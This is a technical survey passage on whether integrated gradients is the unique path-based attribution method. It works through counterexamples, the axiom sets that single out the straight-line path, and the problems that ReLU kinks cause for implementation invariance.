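Monotonicity is essential even when the endpoints are equal. Consider the path that goes from $(0,0)$ right to $(1,0)$, up to $(1,1)$, straight back to $(0,0)$, up to $(0,1)$ and right to $(1,1)$. It follows both switching orders forwards and the diagonal backwards, so its attributions are twice the Shapley-Shubik attributions minus the IG attributions. Both rules preserve symmetry, so this path does too. For $x_1^2x_2$ it gives $(\frac13, \frac23)$, whereas IG gives $(\frac23, \frac13)$. None of the papers discussed here contains this example. The path satisfies the 2017 paper's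 formal definition of a path, which omits monotonicity, as Lundstrom and colleagues noted.

### Counterexamples with monotone paths

To build a monotone counterexample, it is enough to follow the straight line when two inputs have equal endpoints and bend the path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do this for two inputs between 0 and 1 with

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + \Delta_i\, t^{\Delta_i^2} .$$

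If $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2$, the exponents are equal and the route is a straight line. For $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, \frac12)$, the exponents are 1 and $\frac14$, so the path is $(t, \frac12 t^{1/4})$. The attributions are

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \tfrac12\, t^{1/4}\, dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2 = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1,$$

compared with 0.25 each under IG. The weighted Aumann-Shapley prices use paths of this kind with fixed weights, which is why they can treat identical goods differently. Here the weights depend only on how far each input moves, so inputs with equal endpoints automatically have equal weights.

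Lerma and Lucas add a quadratic term to the straight line from $p$ to $q$:

$$\gamma_i(t) = p_i + t\,(q_i - p_i) - t(1-t)\,D\,\operatorname{sgn}(q_i - p_i), \qquad D = (p_1 - p_2)^2 + (q_1 - q_2)^2 .$$

The term vanishes when the two inputs have equal endpoints, because then $D = 0$. They included the sign function, which is 1 for an increase and $-1$ for a decrease, to make the paths monotone. But it does not always succeed. From $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 1)$, $D$ is 0.81 and the first coordinate is

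$$\gamma_1(t) = 0.81t^2 - 0.71t .$$

It first falls to about $-0.16$ at $t \approx 0.44$, then rises to 0.1. In general the path is monotone if and only if each input moves by at least $D$. We can ensure this by replacing $D$ with the smallest of $D$, $|q_1 - p_1|$ and $|q_2 - p_2|$, so they are still right that requiring monotone paths does not make the straight line unique. The original formula already gives a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \frac12)$, because $D$ is 0.25 there.

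Lerma and Lucas admit that their example is an artificial modification of the straight line, and the one with powers of $t$ looks no less contrived. The serial rule, which raises all demands at equal speed and stops each when it is met, provides a counterexample that nobody designed for the purpose. To extend it to any baseline, let every input move towards its final value at speed 1 and stop on arrival:

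$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i)\, \min(t, |\Delta_i|) .$$

Two inputs with equal endpoints then move together, so the method preserves symmetry. The path is monotone, but it is straight only if all the inputs that move travel the same distance. The critics of Theorem 1 discussed here do not use this example, but it follows directly from their argument, and the serial rule is much older than the theorem.

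| Path | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lerma and Lucas | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Serial | 0.375 | 0.125 |

All four rows are for $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, \frac12)$, and all four methods preserve symmetry.

The serial path also has its own rationale, because it protects those with small demands from the size of larger ones. Similar protection can be attractive when attributing a network's output. Suppose the output is the total brightness of two pixels up to a limit of 1, $F = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, with a black baseline and input $(1, 3)$. IG attributes 0.25 to the first pixel and 0.75 to the second, in proportion to their brightness. The serial path attributes 0.5 to each, because the output reaches its limit when both pixels are at 0.5. If the second pixel brightens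 from 3 to 9, the output remains at 1 and the first pixel's serial attribution stays at 0.5, but its IG attribution falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

Moving inputs at equal speed makes sense for pixels, which share a unit, but much less sense for inputs such as age and income. Affine scale invariance rules out the serial path. Together with symmetry and monotone paths, it leaves only the straight line.

### A stronger symmetry axiom

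The obvious remedy is to extend the symmetry axiom to unequal endpoints. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried this with an axiom they call strong symmetry-preserving. Write $x^*$ and $x'^*$ for the input and the baseline with the values of $x_i$ and $x_j$ exchanged. If $F$ is symmetric in the two inputs, the axiom requires

$$A_i(x, x', F) = A_j(x^*, x'^*, F) .$$

For the product $x_1x_2$, the first input's attribution when the final values are 1 and $\frac12$ must equal the second input's attribution when they are $\frac12$ and 1. When the two inputs have the same endpoints, exchanging those endpoints changes nothing, so the axiom reduces to the original one.

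This is still not enough. Their counterexample follows the straight line everywhere except in two mirror-image problems. From $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ it changes $x_1$ first, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ it changes $x_2$ first. For $x_1x_2$ the attributions are $(0, 2)$ in the first problem and $(2, 0)$ in the second, so the axiom holds. IG gives $(\frac12, \frac32)$ and $(\frac32, \frac12)$. The axiom compares each problem with its mirror image, so any path satisfies it as long as the mirror-image problem gets the mirror-image path.

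The serial path always passes this test, because swapping two inputs' endpoints also swaps their movements. It also satisfies full anonymity, which covers functions that are not symmetric as well. Strengthening a symmetry axiom in this way cannot exclude a rule that does not depend on the inputs' names.

The economists' consistency axiom rules out some methods that symmetry allows, because it compares two inputs with different final values within a single problem. For example, if color doesn't affect cost, one red car and two blue ones must share their total cost in the ratio one to two. IG always divides the cost this way, but the serial rule generally does not. Symmetry allows both rules here because it applies only when the two demands are equal.

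### Averages of paths

Theorem 1 concerns methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as the Shapley-Shubik rule, satisfy the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed. In their example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, IG attributes everything to the smaller input, while the Shapley-Shubik rule splits the total equally. They call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

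If a method can average over paths, uniqueness fails even for equal endpoints, because averaging any path with its mirror image restores symmetry between two inputs. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the path $(t, t^2)$ attributes 0.5 to $x_1$ and the path $(t^2, t)$ attributes 0.8. Their average is 0.65, compared with 0.667 for IG and 0.5 for the Shapley-Shubik rule. Averaging other curves with their mirror images gives other symmetry-preserving mixtures.

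In the 2017 paper, Proposition 2 holds only if the term "path methods" includes mixtures, but Theorem 1 can be true only if the term excludes them. None of the paper's axioms rules out mixtures.

There are practical reasons for setting the Shapley-Shubik rule aside. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 inputs, and even a single switching order requires 10,000 evaluations of the network. The switching orders also pass through pictures in which some pixels have their final values and the rest are still black. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that such pictures may be very different from anything in the training data and could distort the attributions. These are sensible reasons to choose a single path, but they apply to many paths besides the straight one. The serial path, for example, also needs only a moderate number of gradient evaluations and brightens all unfinished pixels together.

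### Guided Integrated Gradients

A path that depends on the model can differ from IG's and still preserve symmetry, even when the endpoints are equal. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) wanted to reduce the attributions that IG often gives to irrelevant parts of a picture. They trace some of this noise to places on the straight line where the output is very sensitive to pixels that have little to do with the prediction. At each step, their method moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives, for instance the lowest 10 per cent, among those that have not yet reached their final values.

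They prove symmetry by noting that two symmetric inputs have equal derivatives while their values are equal, so the method selects either both or neither. If the inputs have equal endpoints, their values therefore stay equal along the whole path. When the function is not symmetric in these inputs, they may follow quite different routes even with the same endpoints.

This does not contradict the uniqueness of IG, because the proof of Theorem 1 fixes a path first and then chooses a test function on which that path fails. A guided path changes with the test function, so the proof does not rule it out. Kapishnikov and colleagues give a different reason, that IG preserves symmetry for every function, whereas other paths may do so for a given function. But their own proof also applies to every function.

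The method is not linear. They list additivity among the properties that deserve further study, but an example with two inputs shows that it fails. Take baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and let the method move one input at a time unless there is a tie.

| Function | Path | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.01x_1$ | $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.01 | 0 |
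| $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_1$ | $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1.01 | 0 |

If the method were additive, the attributions in the last row would be 0.51 and 0.5. But the tiny extra term gives $x_1$ the larger derivative at the start, so $x_2$ moves first, while its own derivative is zero, and receives no attribution. The same jump occurs however small the extra term is, so the method isn't continuous either. The other three axioms of Proposition 2 still hold because they do not require different functions to share a path. Linearity is the main axiom that excludes adaptive methods, and symmetry plays no part.

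Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions matched human annotations of where the objects were, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation of object and background pixels and 0.5 for chance. On photographs classified by an Inception network, the adaptive path raised the score from 0.655 for IG to 0.712. On 165 retinal images used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but a version forced to return to the straight line at 20 points reached 0.863. Using this score to compare methods assumes that the network relies on the regions people marked, so the results are weak evidence about which attributions describe the network correctly.

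### The case for the straight line without uniqueness

Straight lines are still the simplest symmetry-preserving paths, and Lerma and Lucas see no reason to adopt another path without a justification. They do not regard their result as an argument against IG. Lundstrom and colleagues also say that rival single-path methods are easy to produce but less simple than IG.

The straight line is a reasonable default for practical work. Its formula requires no choices beyond the baseline, and a computer can evaluate all the gradients at once because the points are known in advance. Guided IG has to compute each step before it can find the next. But simplicity is no substitute for the missing theorem. The serial path also takes only one line to define, and it has a justification. Whether a path is straight also depends on how the inputs are measured, as the tunnel example showed.

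For the inside of a network, Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attributing activity in one layer to activity in an earlier one, makes a different argument by adding a condition about coordinates. A hidden layer's activity is a vector, or list of numbers, that can be described along many different sets of axes. The condition requires that if we turn the axes until one points from a baseline of zero to the current vector, that direction receives the whole attribution and the others receive nothing, since the vector has no component along them.

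The straight line meets the condition because it never leaves that one direction. A curved path moves out along the other axes and back, which produces non-zero attributions for some functions. The argument requires us to keep the same curve when we rotate the axes. If we instead reapplied the serial rule in the new coordinates, only one coordinate would change and it would receive the entire attribution, so the serial rule would also meet the condition.

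Apollo Research offers only a sketch of a proof, which also relies on applying Friedman's theorem to networks without non-decreasing positivity. It justifies the condition by arguing that hidden layers have no obviously preferred axes. Pixels and words do have preferred axes, since each coordinate or block of coordinates corresponds to something a person can point to. The argument is therefore weaker for the explanations of predictions that IG was designed to give.

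## Axiom sets that do single out integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance (ASI). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved this in their 2023 preprint, along with three uniqueness theorems that don't assume a path method. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2025. All four theorems concern methods that depend only on the input, a single baseline and the function the model computes, so these methods satisfy implementation invariance by definition.

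| Distinctive condition | Other axioms | Rules considered | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and ASI | none | monotone path methods | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | linearity, completeness, ASI, NDP | all baseline methods | analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | linearity, completeness, dummy | all baseline methods | analytic functions |
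| Monomial rule | linearity, continuity of Taylor approximation | all baseline methods | analytic functions |

The theorems cover a ReLU network only where IG is defined. Adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP) extends the theorem that uses symmetric monotonicity to these networks.

### Why affine scale invariance closes the symmetry gap

Let $T$ change the unit and zero point of one input, replacing $x_i$ with $cx_i + d$ for some $c \neq 0$. ASI requires

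$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

For example, $F$ might take a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. $F \circ T^{-1}$ takes the temperature in Celsius, converts it to Fahrenheit and applies $F$. The baseline must be converted too, so 32°F becomes 0°C. ASI does not guarantee the same attributions if the baseline is set to 0 in both units, because 0°F and 0°C are different temperatures.

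The symmetry axiom fails to single out IG because it applies only when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same final value. ASI lets us give all inputs the same endpoints. If every input differs from its baseline, the change of units

$$T_i(z) = \frac{z - x_i'}{\Delta_i}$$

sends every baseline value to 0 and every final value to 1. A path method that satisfies ASI must therefore get its attributions from a single path $\gamma$, which runs from all zeros to all ones. In the original units this path becomes

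$$x_i' + \Delta_i\,\gamma_i(t),$$

a stretched copy of $\gamma$. On $\gamma$ itself every pair of inputs has equal endpoints, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces their coordinates to stay equal all the way. The path $\gamma$ is then the diagonal, and every stretched copy of a diagonal is a straight line.

One of the earlier counterexamples, the path with exponents $\Delta_i^2$, violates ASI. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \frac12)$, it gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1. If we measure the second input in units half as large, the input becomes $(1,1)$ and the model becomes $\frac12x_1x_2$. The same method then follows the straight line and gives attributions of 0.25 each.

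The preprint claimed that every baseline and input can be stretched in this way. The published version requires every input to differ from its baseline, since no change of unit can send two equal values to 0 and 1. The theorem still holds when some inputs equal their baselines, because those inputs stay constant along a monotone path and we can apply the argument to the others. Like the 2017 proof, the preprint's proof omits the speeds of the inputs, and the area argument repairs it in the same way.

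Economists already had the main axioms. Their rescaling axiom permits the weighted Aumann-Shapley prices, and symmetry makes the weights equal. Affine scale invariance (ASI) also covers shifts of the zero point, which have no counterpart in cost sharing because the baseline there is always zero demand.

Uniqueness in this theorem depends on the restriction to a single path, because mixtures such as the Shapley-Shubik rule also satisfy symmetry and ASI. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer a single path because it takes the least computation, which is a practical reason rather than a principle about attribution.

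ASI is doubtful when inputs share a meaningful unit, as pixels do, because it rules out methods that use the fact that one pixel brightened twice as much as another. The serial path depends on relative changes like this.

The argument that units are arbitrary would also justify a stronger axiom than ASI. An analyst can record income in dollars or as a logarithm, but ASI doesn't cover this change because it isn't affine. Anyone who wants attributions to survive such changes has to give up IG, as in the example of the tunnel's width and cross-sectional area.

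### Proportional shares

Proportionality, the economists' average cost pricing for homogeneous goods, allows a much broader theorem. If $F$ depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, there must be a single number $c$ with

$$A_i(x, 0, F) = c\,x_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only baseline method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness, ASI and NDP. Their theorem repairs an earlier claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, which relied on a faulty reduction to cost sharing.

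The proof starts with cost functions with a zero baseline. NDP makes all their cost shares non-negative, so Friedman and Moulin's theorem applies and gives the Aumann-Shapley rule. Adding and then removing a linear function, as in the proof of the repaired Proposition 2, extends the result to other analytic models. ASI then extends it to all baselines.

Friedman and Moulin also assumed dummy, which is missing from this list. It follows from the other axioms, at least for polynomials, which is enough because NDP makes the attributions continuous. Take $x_1^2$ as a function of two inputs and write

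$$2x_1^2 = (3x_1+x_2)^2 - 2(2x_1+x_2)^2 + (x_1+x_2)^2 .$$

By ASI we can measure $x_1$ in units a third as large, and proportionality then gives $x_2$ the amount $x_2(3x_1+x_2)$ of the first square. Treating the other squares in the same way, $x_2$ receives

$$x_2(3x_1+x_2) - 2x_2(2x_1+x_2) + x_2(x_1+x_2) = 0,$$

as dummy requires.

In the published version, proportionality applies only if the model's domain contains zero. If every input ranges from 1 to 2, the axiom has no effect, and the Shapley-Shubik rule also satisfies every axiom in the list. The theorem therefore needs a domain that contains zero, a condition missing from its statement.

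Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. They give the example of investors whose joint return depends only on the total amount they invest. Every dollar contributes equally to the return, so paying the investors in proportion to their investments seems fair.

The right attribution is less clear for an alarm that goes off when two sensor readings add up to more than 1. Suppose the readings are 0.9 and 0.2, and the model's output rises steeply but smoothly from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Proportionality attributes about 0.82 to the larger reading and 0.18 to the smaller, but removing either one would have silenced the alarm. For someone who wants to know how the alarm could have been prevented, the equal split of the Shapley-Shubik rule is at least as reasonable.

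### Symmetric monotonicity

Young's monotonicity principle compares the charge for one product under two cost functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend it to comparisons between different inputs. Their axiom, symmetric monotonicity, requires that if $x_i$ and $x_j$ both differ from their baselines, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j} \text{ throughout the box} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{\Delta_i} \le \frac{A_j(x,x',G)}{\Delta_j} .$$

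Dividing an input's attribution by its displacement from the baseline gives an attribution per unit, the counterpart of a price. An input that doesn't change from its baseline must receive zero attribution. For analytic models, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness and dummy.

Dummy is redundant. If $F$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, its derivative in $x_i$ is the same as that of the zero function, so $x_i$ must get the same attribution under both. Linearity makes this attribution zero.

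The proof transfers powers from one input to another until only one input is left. To see how, take $x_1^2x_2$ with a zero baseline and input $(1,2)$:

1. The function $\frac13x_2^3$ depends only on $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets the whole total of $\frac83$, or $\frac43$ per unit.
2. The derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, the same as the derivative of $\frac13x_2^3$ in $x_2$. So $x_1$ must also get $\frac43$ per unit of $x_1x_2^2$, which is $\frac43$ in all. The total is 4, which leaves $\frac83$ for $x_2$, again $\frac43$ per unit.
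3. The derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, the same as the derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_2$. So $x_1$ gets $\frac43$ of $x_1^2x_2$, and $x_2$ gets the remaining $\frac23$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use induction to do this for every product of powers, and linearity extends the result to polynomials. For any other analytic function $F$, they choose polynomials whose derivatives in $x_i$ lie just below and just above that of $F$. By monotonicity, the attribution to $x_i$ lies between the attributions for these polynomials, and those attributions converge to the same value.

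Friedman's theorem also helps explain why the path must be straight. Every mixture of monotone path methods satisfies monotonicity for a single input, because it weights that input's derivative by a non-negative measure. The comparison between inputs excludes all but one of these mixtures, because it requires the measures for any two inputs to be the same after we divide each by the distance its input moves. If we picture the measures as a flow of water from baseline to input, the water must move parallel to $\Delta$ everywhere, so it can never leave the straight line.

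This comparison is hard to justify when the inputs have a natural order. Suppose a farm's harvest is the area planted in spring times the yield per hectare, which depends on the summer weather. Compared with last year, the area rises from 10 to 12 hectares and the yield from 5 to 7 tonnes, so the harvest grows by 34 tonnes. The area was settled before the summer, so it added 10 tonnes at the old yield, and the weather then added 24. Symmetric monotonicity rules out this attribution and requires 12 tonnes for the area and 22 for the yield, even though the attribution satisfies Young's principle for each input separately.

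Symmetric monotonicity also implies proportionality. If $F$ depends only on the sum of the inputs, its partial derivatives are all equal, so the attributions per unit of input must be equal too. The alarm is therefore a difficult case for both axioms.

### The monomial rule

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, start from a different question. They ask how a method should divide a monomial, which is a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from its baseline:

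$$F(x) = (x_1-x_1')^{m_1}\cdots(x_n-x_n')^{m_n}, \qquad M = m_1 + \dots + m_n .$$

If a gradient-based method satisfies a natural continuity condition, its attributions for monomials determine its attributions for all analytic functions.

For IG the answer takes two lines. At time $t$ on the straight line, each factor $x_j - x_j'$ equals $t\Delta_j$. Differentiating in $x_i$ brings down the exponent $m_i$ and removes one factor $t\Delta_i$, so

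$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 m_i\, t^{M-1}\, \frac{\Delta_1^{m_1}\cdots\Delta_n^{m_n}}{\Delta_i}\, dt = \frac{m_i}{M}\;\Delta_1^{m_1}\cdots\Delta_n^{m_n} .$$

Input $i$ gets the fraction $m_i/(m_1+\dots+m_n)$ of the total, regardless of how far each input has moved. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline and input $(2,2)$, the total is $2^{101}$, and IG attributes $\frac{100}{101}$ of it to $x_1$ and $\frac{1}{101}$ to $x_2$. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and IG's split equitable, since $x_1$ enters the product 100 times and $x_2$ only once.

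The exponents that matter are those measured from the baseline. For $x_1^2x_2$ with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, let $u = x_1 - 1$. Then

$$x_1^2x_2 = x_2 + 2ux_2 + u^2x_2 .$$

At the input, the three terms equal 1, 2 and 1. The first goes entirely to $x_2$, the second is split equally, and two thirds of the third goes to $x_1$. The attributions are therefore $\frac53$ to $x_1$ and $\frac73$ to $x_2$, whereas a zero baseline would give a two-to-one split.

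Aumann and Shapley's uniqueness proof contained the simplest case of the monomial rule, in which the holders of two resources split the worth of a product equally. The weighted-sum proof for Aumann-Shapley prices fixes the shares for every other monomial. In both proofs, the shares follow from more general axioms, whereas here the monomial rule is the axiom.

The theorem extends from monomials to all analytic functions by requiring that the attributions for the Taylor polynomials of $F$ around the baseline converge to those for $F$. Its formal statement lists only this condition and the monomial rule, but the paper's summary table adds linearity. Linearity is necessary, because without it a method could follow IG on monomials and the Shapley-Shubik rule on all other functions and still satisfy both stated conditions.

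A more serious problem is that the Taylor series of an analytic function may converge only near the baseline. For example, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which many networks use, increases by 0.48 as $z$ rises from 0 to 4, but its Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7 give changes of 1, −0.33, 1.8 and −1.65, and the swings keep growing. With a single input, completeness requires the IG attribution to equal the change, so the polynomials' attributions do not converge and IG fails the continuity condition. The theorem is correct for functions whose series converge throughout the box, such as polynomials, exponentials and sines. To cover the rest, we can replace the Taylor polynomials with any polynomials that approximate $F$ and its first derivatives over the whole box.

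The monomial rule is least plausible for inputs that can only be on or off, such as whether a word occurs in a message. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always 0 or 1, then $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ agree on every possible message, since both equal 1 when the two words are present and 0 otherwise. Yet IG attributes 99 per cent of the output to the first word under the first formula and 50 per cent under the second, only because the formulas differ at intermediate values that no message can have.

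Polynomials also make IG easier to compute. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) designs a network for graph data, such as molecules, whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. The network replaces ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, with $\theta$ learned in training. Each block at most doubles the degree, so a network with $L$ blocks has degree at most $2^L$, and its derivatives along the straight line have degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard way of choosing points and weights for numerical integration, uses $m$ points to integrate polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. Computing IG exactly, apart from rounding error, therefore needs only $2^{L-1}$ gradient evaluations, or four for three blocks.

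The number of evaluations the method needs doubles with every block and reaches 512 for ten blocks. The guarantee also applies only to the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, because that conversion isn't polynomial. Feng and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Hesse and co-workers, who showed that networks without bias terms need only one gradient evaluation when the baseline is zero. Such a network's output is proportional to $t$ along the line from zero, as if $M$ were 1 in the monomial calculation, so the derivatives stay constant. Both approaches make the integral along the straight line exact, but neither gives a reason to choose that line.

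### Fixing the path first

A theorem from March 2026 separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, take a smooth path $\gamma$ as given and define the trace of input $i$ as

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t),$$

the rate at which that input changes the output at time $t$. They require completeness, linearity and a version of dummy under which an input with zero trace gets nothing. The attribution to $x_i$ may depend on the model only through $h_i$, and it must vary continuously with $h_i$. It must also stay the same if we travel along the path at a different speed. Their theorem states that the attribution must then be $\int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$, the usual path integral.

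The theorem also assumes that for every model $F$ and input $i$ there is another model with the same trace for $i$ and zero traces for all other inputs. Uniqueness then follows in a few steps. Input $i$ gets the same attribution under both models because its trace is the same. Under the second model the other inputs get zero attribution, so by completeness input $i$ gets the whole change in output, which is the integral of its trace. This argument doesn't use linearity, continuity or the condition on speed. The assumption can fail if the path crosses itself, since the model has the same gradient on both visits to the crossing point.

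None of these axioms compares one path with another, so the theorem holds separately for each path. For $x_1^2x_2$ with a zero baseline and input $(1,2)$, the attributions must be $\frac43$ and $\frac23$ on the straight line, but 1 and 1 on the curve $(t, 2t^2)$. The axioms give no reason to prefer either path. The theorem also assumes much of what Friedman's theorem proves. Friedman derived the paths from axioms about whole cost functions, whereas here the rule can depend on the model's behavior only along a path chosen in advance.

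Zhang and colleagues choose the path by a separate principle, optimal transport, which moves one probability distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For images, they look for a flow that turns random noise into realistic pictures with the smallest average squared speed, and follow it backwards from the picture they want to explain. In the ideal case each picture travels in a straight line, so the method is IG with a baseline that depends on the picture. Optimal transport then determines the baseline, which is given in advance in the other theorems. In practice they train a network to approximate the flow, and the resulting paths can bend. They don't claim that transport paths are better than all others.

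The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that each uniqueness theorem for IG fixes "the attribution class and the path in advance". This is true of the theorem by Zhang and colleagues but mostly wrong about the ones the survey cites, which are by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. Of these, only the theorem with symmetry and ASI assumes a path method, and its axioms still determine which path. The theorems with proportionality and symmetric monotonicity start from all baseline methods and derive the straight line. The objection is stronger against the monomial rule, which mentions no path but prescribes IG's attributions for every monomial, so accepting the rule is nearly the same as accepting IG.

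The survey is right that the theorems restrict the class of methods to those that compare the input with one baseline. A method that averages over many baselines, such as Expected Gradients, generally fails completeness for any single one. But the survey overstates IG's uniqueness. It reports that completeness, linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance and the two sensitivity axioms single out IG within the classes of methods that the original papers considered. These are the 2017 axioms without ASI, and the serial path also satisfies all of them.

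The survey also argues that the case for IG is stronger because several sets of axioms lead to it, but these sets are not independent. Symmetric monotonicity implies both proportionality and NDP, so someone who rejects proportional shares for the alarm has to reject two of the four theorems.

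## Functions with kinks and jumps

The uniqueness theorems cover a ReLU network only where integrated gradients (IG) is defined, and IG is undefined for some inputs. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, has a kink wherever the two largest values tie. Decision trees have no slopes and jump from one value to another. Economists met both problems with the Aumann-Shapley rule, because the cheapest production method can change abruptly as output grows and many facilities have a fixed cost.

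### Completeness needs a condition on the path

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed completeness for every function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable have zero total length, area or volume. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is false even for functions of one input. Their counterexample is the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 as its input does. It equals $\frac12$ on the middle third of the interval, $\frac14$ and $\frac34$ on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. The lengths of these flat stretches add up to 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. IG therefore attributes 0 to the only input, although the function rises by 1.

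The Cantor function can do this because its steepness is unbounded. Between 0 and $3^{-k}$ it rises by $2^{-k}$, an average slope of $1.5^k$. ReLU, max and linear layers have bounded steepness, so a network built from them is Lipschitz continuous. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point.

Even this is not enough when there are two or more inputs, because a path then has zero volume and can lie entirely within the exceptional set. Take $F = \max(x_1,x_2)$ and the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so a small increase in $x_1$ raises the maximum but a small decrease has no effect. The same holds for $x_2$, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on the line and IG's integrand is undefined along the whole path.

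Lerma and Lucas's theorem supplies the missing condition. If $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, $\gamma$ is a smooth path, and $F$ is differentiable at $\gamma(t)$ for almost every $t$, then

$$\int_\gamma \nabla F \cdot d\gamma = F(\gamma(1)) - F(\gamma(0)).$$

The proof uses the fact that a smooth path has bounded speed, which makes $t \mapsto F(\gamma(t))$ Lipschitz too. The change in a Lipschitz function of one variable equals the integral of its derivative, which rules out anything like the Cantor function. By assumption, the chain rule applies at almost every point of the path, as in the proof for smooth functions.

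Later papers often leave out the condition on the path. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies the theorem to any continuous, piecewise-differentiable model, which includes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes using subgradients at kinks. For a convex function, a subgradient at a point is the slope of any plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. On the line $x_1 = x_2$, the subgradients of the maximum are all the pairs $(s, 1-s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, so this convention allows every division of the total.

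### One function, several programs

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that the slope of ReLU is undefined at its kink at zero, but that programmers often set it to 0. The attributions then depend on how someone wrote the program.

There are two obvious ways to compute the maximum with a ReLU:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) + x_1 .$$

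Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the argument of the ReLU is always zero, so the program sets the ReLU's derivative to zero and only the other term contributes. The first version attributes everything to $x_2$ and the second to $x_1$. Both satisfy completeness, but they give different attributions for the same function, so implementation invariance fails, and symmetry fails too.

A common remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

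$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha} .$$

As $\alpha$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, but its slope at zero is $\frac12$ for every $\alpha$. Both versions of the maximum then give $(\frac12,\frac12)$, the only split that satisfies completeness and symmetry.

Softplus does not restore implementation invariance in general. For example, applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, but applying softplus twice gives a slope at zero of $\frac23 \cdot \frac12 = \frac13$, compared with $\frac12$ for applying it once, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

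| Program | Function | ReLU slope 0 at zero | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | $x_1$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | $x_1$ | 0, 1 | 5/6, 1/6 |

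The last two programs compute $x_1$, a function with no kinks. With the usual convention, both attribute the whole change to $x_2$, which has no effect on the output, so the dummy axiom also fails. Softplus fixes the first of these programs but not the second.

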